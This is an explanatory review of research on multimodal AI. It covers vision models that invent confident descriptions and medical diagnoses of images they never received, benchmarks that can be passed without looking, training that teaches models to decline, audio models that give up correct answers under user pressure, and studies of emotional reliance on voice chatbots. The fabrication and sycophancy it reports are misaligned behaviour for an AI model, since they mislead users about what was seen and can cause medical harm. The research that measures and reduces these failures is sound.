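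The footage may also matter, because slurred speech can have an innocent explanation, while an offensive remark on camera is harder to explain away. Grohmann and colleagues also note that half of the videos in the earlier research were somewhat familiar to participants, which may have made them harder to dismiss. In *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* (2024), Schiff and colleagues describe the weakness of such denials against video as current, not permanent. Both teams ran their experiments before the release of generators such as Sora 2, when "it's a deepfake" was a less plausible excuse.

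## When an AI system describes an image or a sound, is it using it?

When someone sends an AI system a photograph of a rash and asks, "Is this shingles?", the answer is useful only if it is grounded in the photograph, meaning that a photograph of a different rash could change it. Some researchers use "grounding" more narrowly. *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit, 2025) defines it as the ability to locate and identify the things in a picture that a text refers to, such as the blisters in the photograph.

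Lack of grounding differs from ordinary hallucination, in which a model adds something that isn't in the picture, such as a fork on a table laid for dinner. One cause of hallucination is that models rely too much on which things usually appear together. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) found that models that depended more on the surrounding scene also invented more objects in ordinary photographs. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit add that answers tend to depend less on the image as they get longer. Still, most of a description that contains a hallucination may come from the picture. An ungrounded answer can be entirely correct even though the model didn't use the picture to reach it. For example, if a user with shingles sends a photograph and asks whether they have it, a model might answer "yes" only because most people who ask this question do.

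Grounding is also easy to confuse with common ground, the linguists' term for what people in a conversation know they share. When a friend looks at the rash and says the blisters on the left seem newer, both people can assume they are looking at the same thing. A fluent reply from an AI system gives the same impression, especially if it mentions details or is spoken by a voice that says "mhmm" at the right moments. But a system can produce such a reply without having received the photograph.

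### Descriptions of pictures that nobody sent

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when the picture is missing. They wrote 200 questions in 20 categories, from chest X-rays to car number plates, and sent them without images or any hint that something was missing. They call it a mirage when a model describes the non-existent image without expressing doubt or mentioning that it is making an assumption. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models.

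The invented details were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas number plate, BYR 3342, and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. Each gave a textbook description of the cells.

Asadi and colleagues ran these tests through the interfaces that developers use. In the companies' own apps, the models detected missing images more often, but adding a line such as "Number of attachments: 1" to the question raised the mirage rates to levels similar to those in the developer interfaces. Software often passes such information to a model along with a file. If the upload fails but the line still arrives, the user may get a confident description instead of a request to try again.

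To see what diagnoses such failures might produce, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image: a skin mole, an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity), a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. They made each request 200 times, and each time the prompt listed an attachment that did not exist. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but overall the model diagnosed diseases more often. These included melanoma, other cancers and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

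A false alarm of this kind could send a healthy person to hospital, but a mirage can also be falsely reassuring. GPT-5 wrote a standard radiology report on a chest X-ray it had not received and concluded that there was no acute abnormality. A patient with pneumonia whose upload had failed might read such a report and decide not to see a doctor.

### High scores without images

Developers usually use benchmarks, standard sets of questions about pictures, to measure how well models understand images. Asadi and colleagues gave four models (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro) six such benchmarks with and without the images. Without images, the models kept an average of 70–80% of their normal scores. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across the benchmarks and was highest for medical ones. The researchers report that in every case the score without images was larger than the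 improvement from adding them.

The more detailed counts they give for three models and three benchmarks don't fully support that last claim.

| Benchmark and model | Correct without images | Correct with images | Correct with images, after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy), GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 22.1% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 23.2% |
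| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine), GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 39.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects), GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 67.1% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 68.2% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 72.8% |

On the two biomedical benchmarks, images more than doubled Gemini 3 Pro's score. On all three benchmarks, it scored lowest of the three models without images and highest with them, so it seems to have depended on them more than the other two did. Guessing also accounts for part of the scores, since most questions had four or five options and a model that picked at random would get 20–25% right.

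The last column shows the scores after the researchers removed every question that at least one of the three models had answered correctly without the image. About a quarter of the questions remained. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the microscopy questions, which is lower than random guessing would give, probably because most of the remaining questions have wording that points towards a wrong answer. These scores therefore don't measure how well the models can see. Asadi and colleagues recommend using them only to compare these three models with each other.

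The researchers also trained a small text-only model on 100,000 question-and-answer pairs about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the large image models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Because the model could not process images, it had to rely on patterns in how the benchmark's questions and answers were written, which the radiologists had no chance to study. The result discredits the benchmark as a test of seeing, but it does not show that the large models ignored the images when they had them.

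GPT-5.1's accuracy fell on all three benchmarks in the table when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. Within MMMU-Pro, it scored lower in 23 subject categories, higher in 5 and the same in 2. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model has two modes, answering cautiously when told the image is missing and using hidden patterns in the questions when the prompt implies an image. They inferred this from the scores and did not examine the model's internal workings. Whatever the mechanism, benchmark designers will miss some questions that don't need the picture if they look for them by asking a model to guess.

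### Why training allows it

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) traces mirages to how developers train image models. Each training example has an image, a question and the right answer. The model gives every possible answer a probability, and the training penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one. This penalty does not measure whether the model used the image.

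To measure grounding separately, they compare the model's probabilities for the right image with its probabilities for another image that could have come with the same question. The difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Grounding is the average over many questions and images:

G = average of KL( p(answer | question, right image) ‖ p(answer | question, other image) )

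Suppose a model gives "yes, shingles" a probability of 90% for a photograph of shingles and 10% for a photograph of insect bites. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9), or about 1.76. If another model gives that answer a probability of 90% for both photographs, the divergence is zero. Users can try a rough version of this test by asking the same question about a different picture.

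A model that ignores images can still do well in training. If the right answer to the shingles question is "yes" in 95% of the training examples, a model that always gives "yes" a probability of 95% has an average loss of only 0.20. A model that reads every photograph perfectly has a loss of zero, so training offers little reward for learning to use the photographs. If only half of the answers were "yes", the loss without the images would be 0.69, and the reward for using them would be more than three times as large. In general, the extra loss from ignoring images equals the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known. Training on more examples of the same kind does not change this.

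To see how predictable the answers to real questions are, Ahmed's team gave five models 4,751 questions from ten collections, without the images. At least one model answered correctly on 2,190 of them, or 46.1%. If the models worked out all of these answers from the text, a model trained on similar questions could learn to answer nearly half of them without using the image.

But that overstates the problem, because five models get five chances to guess. With four options, the probability that at least one of five random guesses is right is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%. Ahmed and colleagues calculate that guessing alone would produce at least one correct answer for 69.9% of their multiple-choice questions and 96.9% of their yes/no questions. The models' actual figures were lower, at 61.0% and 86.2%. The other 1,935 questions, which had no answer options, are better evidence. For 17.5% of these, or about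 340 questions, at least one model was right. How much the images improved accuracy also varied, from about 1 percentage point on medical exam questions to 77 points on scanned documents.

A model might ignore images because training gives it little reward for looking at them, but that doesn't explain why it would describe an image that isn't there. Ahmed and colleagues argue that ordinary training never covers missing images, since every training question comes with the right one. When the image is missing, the model may in effect fill in the one most likely to accompany the question. People tend to collect and ask about medical images that show something notable, which would explain why Gemini 3 Pro so often described disease in scans that didn't exist.

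One of their experiments fits this account. Further training with only correct pictures raised the image model Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate on blank and wrong pictures from 44.7% to 96.4%. But the training answers were also very short, and that alone may have caused much of the increase. Instructing the original model to answer directly raised its rate to 89.9%. If other models behave the same way, developers who ask voice assistants for one or two short sentences could be making them less likely to mention a missing picture.

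### Teaching a model to decline

The remedy follows from this explanation. Ahmed and colleagues first trained the part of the model that links images and language to match each question with the right image rather than a wrong one. They then showed the model 3,000 questions in four versions: with the right image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of a different kind. The model learned to answer when it had the right image and to decline otherwise.

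They applied this method to ten models, training some more than once, and tested them on 1,000 new questions. Before training, the models treated between 45.0% and 88.2% of the blank or wrong images as if they supported the question. After training, they did so with 2.9% to 18.1%. The averages for four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B show where the method worked best.

| Image shown with the question | Measure | Before | After |
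|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | Mirages | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong image, different kind | Mirages | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image, same kind | Mirages | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right image | Failures to answer | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Wrong images of the same kind as the right one remained a problem, and they may be the most dangerous in practice. A hospital's software is more likely to attach another patient's X-ray than a picture of a cat, and a doctor who reads only the report may not notice the error. The last row shows the method's drawback, which is that the trained model failed to answer about one in seven questions that came with the right image. In one run of another model, InternVL3-8B, the mirage rate fell to 2.9%, but the model failed to answer 44.3% of the questions with valid images, and its accuracy on them dropped from 52.9% to 35.9%.

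The wrong and blank images were essential. General training in refusing unanswerable questions, which always included a valid picture, left the mirage rate at 77.3%. The full method also reduced mirages from 38.0% to 5.2% on a separate benchmark, but it did not significantly improve results on a test of ordinary hallucinations and visual illusions. Training a model to notice that a picture is missing or wrong does not seem to help it describe the right one more accurately.

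Another AI model judged whether each answer was a mirage, and people who checked a sample found that it overcounted mirages. They put the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate at 39.4%, compared with the judge's 44.8%, but they also found a large improvement after training. The original version with 72 billion parameters had a lower rate, 28.1%, so greater size reduces mirages but doesn't eliminate them. The ten models in the main test were all much smaller than the commercial systems that Asadi and colleagues studied.

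As another safeguard, Asadi's team suggests running the question with and without the image and comparing the answers. If they are the same, the system can raise an alarm. In a companion study of models that interpret heart images, the team reports that such checks reduced the mirage rate to zero without reducing diagnostic accuracy. But questions whose answers are obvious from the text could set off false alarms, because even a model that uses the image should give the same answer both times.

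### When the picture is there

People usually send the picture, so the more important question is whether models sometimes answer without using images they have received. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this inside two openly available models, one small and one with about 32 billion parameters. They asked each question with and without its image. If the model gave the same answer in similar words both times, they labelled the answer it gave with the image "mirage-like". If the model had pointed out the missing image or expressed uncertainty without it, they labelled the answer it gave with the image "non-mirage-like".

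They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict these labels from the models' internal activity while the image was present. To keep the probes from relying on the topic, they used pairs of questions about the same image that differed slightly in wording but had led to different labels. On radiology questions, probes of one part of the network were right 75% of the time for the small model and 72% for the large one, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that read only the text of the answers managed about 60%. The activity therefore contains information about the label that is hard to get from the wording alone.

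Another type of probe, which compared the activity with and without the image, reached 96–97% on the same questions. This high accuracy is less surprising than it looks, because the researchers had also based the labels on such a comparison.

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that mirages have two causes. A model may answer from the text alone, or it may form something like a false image internally and answer from that. Rewriting questions to remove clues could fix only the first problem. They present this as a hypothesis and acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. Their labels are also limited, because a model that reads an X-ray correctly may give the same answer it would have guessed without it. A "mirage-like" answer therefore doesn't prove that the model ignored the image. To show that, researchers would have to change the activity that the probes detect and see whether the answers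 become more or less dependent on the picture.

### Answers about sounds that don't need the sound

Audio models have similar problems. Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, tested eight models on three benchmarks and found that the models kept 60–72% of their scores without any audio. In one question, the model had to identify the source of a "moo" sound, which is possible from the wording alone.

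These percentages also include lucky guesses. On the benchmark MMAU, the models averaged 68.6% with audio and 44.6% without, and random guessing would give 25%. Without audio, they therefore kept 65% of their total score but only 45% of the part above chance. The same correction gives 29% and 42% for the other two benchmarks. Text clues still matter, but most of the models' above-chance score depended on the sound.

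Results for medical recordings are similar. In *MedMosaic* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 60.5% of questions correctly with the audio and 38.1% without it. A model that asks for a missing recording serves the user well but may lose points on a test. *ESCUCHA* (2026), a Spanish speech benchmark, tested three text-only models on questions without the audio. One scored 41.0%, well above the 23% expected by chance. The other two declined to answer 53% and 32% of the questions, often asking for the audio, and scored only 23.8% and 19.5% because the benchmark counted each refusal as a wrong answer. A developer choosing among these models by score would pick the one that guessed most readily.

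### Giving up a right answer to a spoken objection

A model may process a recording correctly and still abandon its answer when the user disagrees. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users against the evidence. In *Hearing is Believing?*, Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues (2026) used misleading cues to test audio models for sycophancy. The cues contained no new evidence. Some were just the question "Are you sure?", some rejected the answer, and some suggested or assumed a wrong one.

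For part of the study, the researchers presented arithmetic and moral questions, together with the user's cue, either in writing or in synthetic speech. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, models from the GPT-4o mini family and an older open model, Qwen2-Audio. The table shows how often, on average, the models changed a correct answer.

| | Written cue | Spoken cue |
|---|---|---|
| Written question | 14.1% | 18.4% |
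| Spoken question | 18.5% | 41.5% |

The rate changed little when only the question or only the cue was spoken, but it more than doubled when both were. Qwen2-Audio accounts for much of the average, since its rate rose from 34.8% with everything in writing to 80.2% with everything spoken. The commercial models showed the same pattern, but their rates rose by fewer percentage points, from 3.6% to 20.5% for Gemini and from 3.8% to 23.9% for the GPT-4o mini family. Valid corrections led the models to fix fewer of their wrong answers when everything was spoken (22.7%) than when everything was in writing (30.6%).

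Yao and colleagues suggest that the models retain a spoken question less reliably and that a spoken objection influences them more. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. It used sums and moral scenarios read aloud, so it shows how models handle spoken conversation rather than whether they treat the content of a recording as reliable.

Other parts of the study used questions about real sounds and music and gave the cues in writing. Audio Flamingo 3, an open model, changed 7% of its correct answers on one benchmark when the user asked "Are you sure?". When the user instead worded the request as if a wrong answer were correct, for example by asking for an analysis of a recording "about" something it did not contain, the model changed 73%. Users may phrase questions this way without meaning to mislead. A parent who asks what is causing the wheeze in a recording of a child's breathing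 has already told the model that there is a wheeze.

Slower speech was associated with slightly less sycophancy, while background noise had no consistent effect. Further training on 5,000 examples made the models less likely to give up correct answers and worked better than changing the instructions. These findings cover exchanges of one or two turns, and the problem could be better or worse in longer conversations.

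### Do people take detail as proof of seeing?

People may naturally assume that a system that describes the shadows in a photograph has processed the photograph. Research so far has come close to testing whether they do, but has not tested it directly. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) asked people to judge a model's answers to questions about images that only the model had received. In one example, the model wrongly answered that a photograph had been taken at noon and mentioned a clock on a building and the position of the shadows. The clock showed a time in the afternoon, but a reader without the picture could not know this.

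The researchers scored each explanation on how well it matched the picture and ruled out other answers. On one set of questions, people who saw this score judged the model's answers correctly 11.1 percentage points more often than people who saw only the explanation, and they believed wrong answers 15.4 points less often. The experiment shows that people need help to judge such explanations, but it does not show how much the visual details convinced them, because everyone received an explanation and nobody received a vaguer one for comparison.

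*The Illusion of Competence* (2024) came closer to this question by limiting a model's visual input. The study gave the model pictures in either colour or greyscale and examined how its explanations affected people's beliefs about what it could do. The explanations tended to make the system seem more capable instead of revealing its limits. But the model always received some version of the picture, so the study tested beliefs about its ability, not about whether it had used the picture at all.

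Two studies of trust offer similar but less direct evidence, since neither measured whether people thought a system had seen something. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people rated their trust in charts that explain AI predictions. Adding explanations written by a model that can read images raised the average rating from 3.76 to 4.01 on a five-point scale. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), people agreed with and trusted a model more when they received extra information that revealed nothing about how it worked.

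There is good evidence that models can describe pictures they never received, and some evidence that explanations make people too trusting, but no direct evidence that visual detail convinces people that a system has looked. An experiment could test this by having people send a photograph that the software secretly withholds from the model half of the time. Participants would get either a detailed or a general reply, then say whether they thought the model had processed their photograph. The images would need to include both everyday scenes and specialist images such as electrocardiograms, because people will probably notice if a reply describes a kitchen other than their own, but few could tell whether a description of an electrocardiogram matches the one they sent.

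## What makes an AI system feel like a person, and what follows over weeks of use?

John Short, Ederyn Williams and Bruce Christie introduced the idea of social presence in *The Social Psychology of Telecommunications* (1976), which compared phone calls and video links with face-to-face meetings. They defined it as how salient the other person is during an exchange, and treated it as a quality of the medium that people could rate on scales such as cold to warm or impersonal to personal. On this theory, a phone call should feel more personal than a letter, and video more personal than a phone call, because each carries more of the other person's tone and expression.

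Those calls always had a human at the other end, so the theory doesn't explain why a machine would produce the same feeling. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University found that people apply social rules to computers even when they know no person is involved. In one experiment, people took a lesson from a computer and then rated its teaching. Their ratings were kinder when they entered them on that computer than on a different one, much as people soften their criticism to a teacher's face. Nass put this down to habit: language and turn-taking normally come from people, so they trigger a social response before anyone thinks about whether it makes sense.

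The main criticism of this theory, known as "computers are social actors" (CASA), is that people may have treated computers as human only because computers were new. Evelien Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023) and found that people no longer treated a desktop computer as if it were human. Heyselaar suggests that the theory may hold only for emerging technology, which could still include talking assistants. Politeness is also a poor measure of social presence, because people can thank a machine without feeling that anyone is there.

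A more recent experiment suggests that politeness doesn't explain everything. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 UK adults chat with an AI system by text for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to it, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high as in a separate study where people had only one conversation with the system. If people were only being polite, the rates should have been similar, though the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies.

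### Timing, tone, attention and memory

One of the simplest cues is the delay before a reply. People in conversation usually begin planning their answer before the other person has finished, so a long silence can sound like reluctance or confusion. GPT-Live avoids such silences by talking while a slower model works on the answer. But the right delay depends on the medium. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' typed debates found the AI more human-like when its replies were shorter and slower.

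A system that interrupts when the user pauses to think, as Advanced Voice Mode sometimes did, doesn't seem to be listening. GPT-Live waits, and stays quiet if the user asks it to. It also says "mhmm", which linguists call a backchannel, a small sound that signals attention. OpenAI tells users that such sounds show that the system is following along, but they don't guarantee that its answer will take account of what the user said.

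Prosody can make a voice seem to respond to the listener's mood, and it made the camera adviser tested by Voorveld and colleagues seem more human-like. Gaze also matters when a system has a face, because people use eye contact to show attention and to signal that it is the other person's turn to speak. A generated face can appear to look at the user simply because software drew its eyes facing forward. The avatar experiments described earlier did not vary gaze separately from the rest of the face, so they can't show how much gaze contributes.

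Kirk and colleagues found that memory had little effect. They gave some participants a model that could use their earlier conversations and others a model that could not. People easily noticed the difference, rating the model's memory at 83.6 out of 100 with access and 33.0 without. Memory made the AI seem slightly more like a friend than a tool, by 3 points on a 100-point scale, but it did not make the conversations more engaging or likeable.

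The system's general manner had a larger effect. Kirk's team used a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to a model's internal activity, to make the AI anything from cold and formal to very warm and sociable. The warmer versions expressed emotions, joked and showed interest in the user. They scored 14.5 points higher than the colder ones for seeming like a friend, and people without the memory feature even thought the warm versions were more tailored to them. But moderately warm models were the most engaging and produced the strongest attachment, while the warmest version put some people off.

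All of these conversations were typed, so a system doesn't need a voice to seem like company. This agrees with Anderl and colleagues' earlier finding that a typed chatbot produced at least as much social presence as Alexa. A voice may add to the impression, but the timing and content of replies can create much of it without one.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o raised the possibility of emotional reliance, or depending on an AI system for comfort or company. Some testers seemed to be forming a bond with the model, including one who said, "This is our last day together." OpenAI warned that a human-like voice could increase the risk of such reliance. It thought these relationships might help lonely people but could also reduce their need for human contact, and it called for research over longer periods.

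The company then ran a trial with the MIT Media Lab, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice with a professional manner, or an engaging voice with more expressive speech. They also assigned each participant to discuss personal topics (such as what they were most grateful for), non-personal topics (such as how historical events shaped technology), or anything they liked. The combinations of format and topic made nine groups of about 109 people each.

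The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use (compulsive use that interferes with life). They first measured dependence and problematic use after a week, so their analysis could miss changes in the first few days. The two voices also had different instructions, which changed what ChatGPT said as well as how it sounded.

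In the first version of the paper, published in March 2025, voice seemed to be better for people than text. The table shows the differences from text after the researchers adjusted for how long each person used ChatGPT. Negative numbers are better.

| Difference from text | Neutral voice | Engaging voice |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (scale of 1 to 4) | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Emotional dependence (1 to 5) | −0.07 | −0.11 |
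| Problematic use (1 to 5) | −0.03 | −0.04 |

These advantages faded as people used ChatGPT for longer each day. Among heavy users, compared with text, the neutral voice was associated with less time with other people and more problematic use. People assigned to personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than those who chose their own topics.

The revised version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports no significant effects of the assigned formats or topics. However, people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

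The adjustment for time probably explains part of the difference between the versions. People spent an average of 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Someone who typed for six minutes a day was unusually keen, while someone who talked to the engaging voice for that long was about average. The adjustment compares these two people, which makes voice look better because keen users tended to have worse outcomes in every format. If the paper's coefficient for time (0.03) means that each extra minute a day was associated with 0.03 points more loneliness, the extra 1.21 minutes with the neutral voice would add about 0.04 points, enough to cancel the whole apparent benefit.

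The first results were also very small. A difference of 0.04 points is about a twentieth of the standard deviation of starting loneliness scores, which was 0.77. On a rough calculation, the trial could reliably detect a difference of at least about 0.08 points. This calculation uses about 327 people per format and assumes that starting scores predicted final scores as strongly as the first version reports. The revised result is therefore fairly good evidence that four weeks of voice conversation didn't have a large average effect on loneliness, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

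The trial has two other limits. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports that 2,539 people joined and only 981 completed it. If the people who left the voice groups differed from those who left the text group, the remaining groups were no longer comparable. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. After four weeks, participants were slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with other people, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could be responsible.

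### Why heavier use does not prove harm

The researchers assigned the format and topic, but participants chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond the daily minimum. Their average use ranged from 1 to almost 28 minutes a day. If one participant's partner moved out in the second week, she might see fewer friends, feel lonelier and start talking to ChatGPT for 20 minutes every night. She would contribute to the link between heavy use and loneliness even if the conversations did her no harm, or helped a little. Adjusting for her loneliness at the start of the study would not fix this, because the breakup happened after it was measured.

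Long-term studies suggest that loneliness and using chatbots for company may each increase the other. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. On a single-question measure of emotional isolation, increased use of chatbots for company predicted increased loneliness. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict how connected they felt later.

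*Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being, and that less contact with other people accounts for the link. This finding doesn't establish the cause, because a move to a new city, for example, could both reduce people's contact with others and lead them to use a companion more.

In the MIT trial, people assigned the engaging voice spent about 40% longer with ChatGPT than people assigned text. The voice probably caused the difference, because the researchers assigned the formats at random, though much of it may be because speaking takes longer than reading. But if long use turns out to be harmful, a voice that keeps people talking could contribute to the harm, even though the trial found no significant difference in how the groups fared on average.

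### Six thousand heavy voice users

Averages can hide a small number of people with serious problems, so Phang and colleagues also examined ordinary ChatGPT use. Starting in late 2024, they identified people who were among the 1,000 heaviest users of Advanced Voice Mode on at least one day. They excluded those who mostly spoke languages other than English and analysed about 6,000 users' English conversations over three months. Automated classifiers checked the transcripts for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the model calling a user by a pet name, so no human had to read them.

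Most of these heavy users showed any given cue rarely or never, often in fewer than 1% of their conversations. In the top tenth, cues appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. Among people who used the service on at least 14 days, emotional cues mostly stayed level or became less common over time, but increased for a small group. OpenAI did not know enough about these users' lives to tell whether the model's behaviour or outside events caused these changes.

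In a preliminary comparison of 398,707 conversations, most emotional cues were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text ones. The difference may partly reflect why people choose voice, since someone who wants company may be more likely to talk than someone who wants help with a spreadsheet. The more expressive Advanced Voice Mode also produced slightly fewer of these cues than the older Standard Voice Mode, which chained separate models together.

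In the MIT trial, which assigned participants a format instead of letting them choose, ChatGPT's text replies contained more emotional cues than those of either voice version. Participants didn't clearly show more emotional cues towards the engaging voice than towards the neutral one. The large difference on the public service therefore probably has more to do with who uses voice, and for what, than with the voice itself. However, the classifiers worked from transcripts, so they would miss a trembling voice or a long sigh.

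### Preferences and attachment can change without a change in loneliness

The topics in the MIT trial did seem to affect an outcome that the main paper did not cover. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, examined whom participants would choose to talk to about personal issues. Over the four weeks, the share who would choose AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. (People could choose both.)

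| Would choose AI for personal issues | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned personal topics | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Free choice of topic | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Assigned non-personal topics | 20.2% | 19.0% |

So talking about personal matters seems to make people more willing to do it again. But the groups already differed at the start by more than 11 percentage points between the top and bottom rows. With about 330 people per topic, random assignment would rarely produce a gap that large, so uneven dropout may have affected the comparison. Shi and colleagues adjusted for starting preferences and still found a clear difference.

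Two shorter experiments by the same team support the result. People had a five-minute typed conversation about an emotional experience with either an AI system or a stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI would choose AI for such a conversation in future, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The difference appeared even among people who had originally asked for a human. But only people who had originally wanted to talk to an AI rated its support as better than a human's.

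Kirk and colleagues also found that people can want an AI system without benefiting from it. Compared with the colder versions of their model, the warmer versions increased sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points out of 100, and interest in future AI companionship by almost 6. People found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging in the twentieth. After a month, warmth had made no discernible difference to people's emotional or social health.

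The researchers also looked for participants who had come to want the AI more while liking it less, which they regard as an early sign of dependency. About 23% fit this pattern. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm model rather than a cold one, one additional person would show it. The pattern is a statistical profile based on ratings, not a diagnosis, and it partly reflects a rise in sadness during the last week, when participants were about to lose access.

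### Relief from loneliness

The case for AI companions rests mainly on shorter studies. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports that talking to a companion app relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than other activities such as watching YouTube. According to the review article *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the relief also appeared over a week of use, and feeling heard seemed to explain it.

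Feeling better after talking to a machine is a real benefit for someone who is awake and alone at three in the morning, even if the machine's "mhmm" gave a false impression of attention. It's less clear whether the relief leads to lasting change.

UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment in which 296 first-semester university students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* points out, however, that the human pairs had an advantage because they had met briefly in person beforehand. They might also become friends offline, which a chatbot can't offer.

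Other randomised studies have found little average change in either direction. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found no overall effect on loneliness or social health among 183 people. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, 52 people reported almost the same dependency on AI after a period of friendly chats (2.66) as after a period of journaling (2.61), and their loneliness didn't differ either. But a six-week study of college students cited in the same review found that a companion designed to support well-being improved it, compared with no app. The system's purpose may therefore matter, since an app that helps people sleep or plan their week could improve their lives even if it isn't an especially good companion.

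These results fit together if a conversation eases loneliness for a while but rarely changes what makes a person lonely. Most of the studies used text, so they don't show whether a voice would make the relief stronger or last longer.

### Screens, telephones and imagined companions

Older adults have taken part in some of the few trials of spoken companions. *AI Applications to Reduce Loneliness Among Older Adults*, a systematic review, includes a 2024 trial by Jones that compared two kinds of voice assistant for daily use. Loneliness scores fell by a median of 0.45 points with a video-based assistant and 0.15 with an audio-only one, a significant difference. Seeing a face may not explain this difference, because a screen can also show photographs, text and activities. An AI companion could also phone people who don't want another device. *Leveraging an AI-Driven Voice Companion to Enhance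 Mental Health in Older Adults* (2025) tested this mainly in nursing and assisted-living facilities, where 28 of the 33 residents approached agreed to take part. This shows that residents are willing to try such calls, but a preliminary study this small can't establish how well they work.

In the future-self trial by Albrecht and colleagues, hope rose almost equally in every format, by 0.37 points with the avatar, 0.37 with the voice and 0.33 with text.

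A study of augmented reality, which places digital images in a view of the user's surroundings, had more worrying results. Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, describes two experiments by Shaphali Gupta, Sumit Saxena and Sonia Kataria. In the second, 350 university students considered a chatbot with high or low emotional intelligence, presented either as a text chat or in augmented reality. The emotionally intelligent version made students feel closer to the chatbot and raised their psychological well-being scores, but lowered their social well-being scores, which included their interest in spending time with people offline. Augmented reality strengthened all three effects.

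But the students hadn't lived with such a companion. Those in the augmented-reality groups watched a video demonstration and imagined the chatbot sitting beside them in their room. The study measures how people expect to feel, or how they respond to the idea, and people often predict their own habits badly. It is a reason to test immersive companions over several weeks, but not evidence that they damage friendships.

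### What GPT-Live's emotional-reliance scores measure

OpenAI now tests its voice models for emotional reliance before releasing them. It gave GPT-Live two sets of difficult spoken prompts and scored how safely the model responded, with 1 as the best possible score. One set came from recordings of users who had agreed to share them. OpenAI generated the other set from its safety policies and converted it to synthetic speech.

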